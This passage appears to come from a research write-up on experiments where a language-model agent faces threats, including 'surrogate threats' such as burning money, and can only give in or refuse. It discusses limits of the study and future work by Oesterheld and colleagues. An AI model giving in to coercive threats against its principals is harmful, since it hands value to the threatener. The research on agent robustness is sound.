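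Each scenario had a clear matching threat, and the model could only give in or refuse. In practice, Bob's agent might respond to the attack advertisements with advertisements of its own, and it's unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. An ordinary threat may also involve a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect.

The experiments tested only the target's side. No threatener had to inspect the agent, decide whether it really cared about burned money, and choose which threat to make. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.
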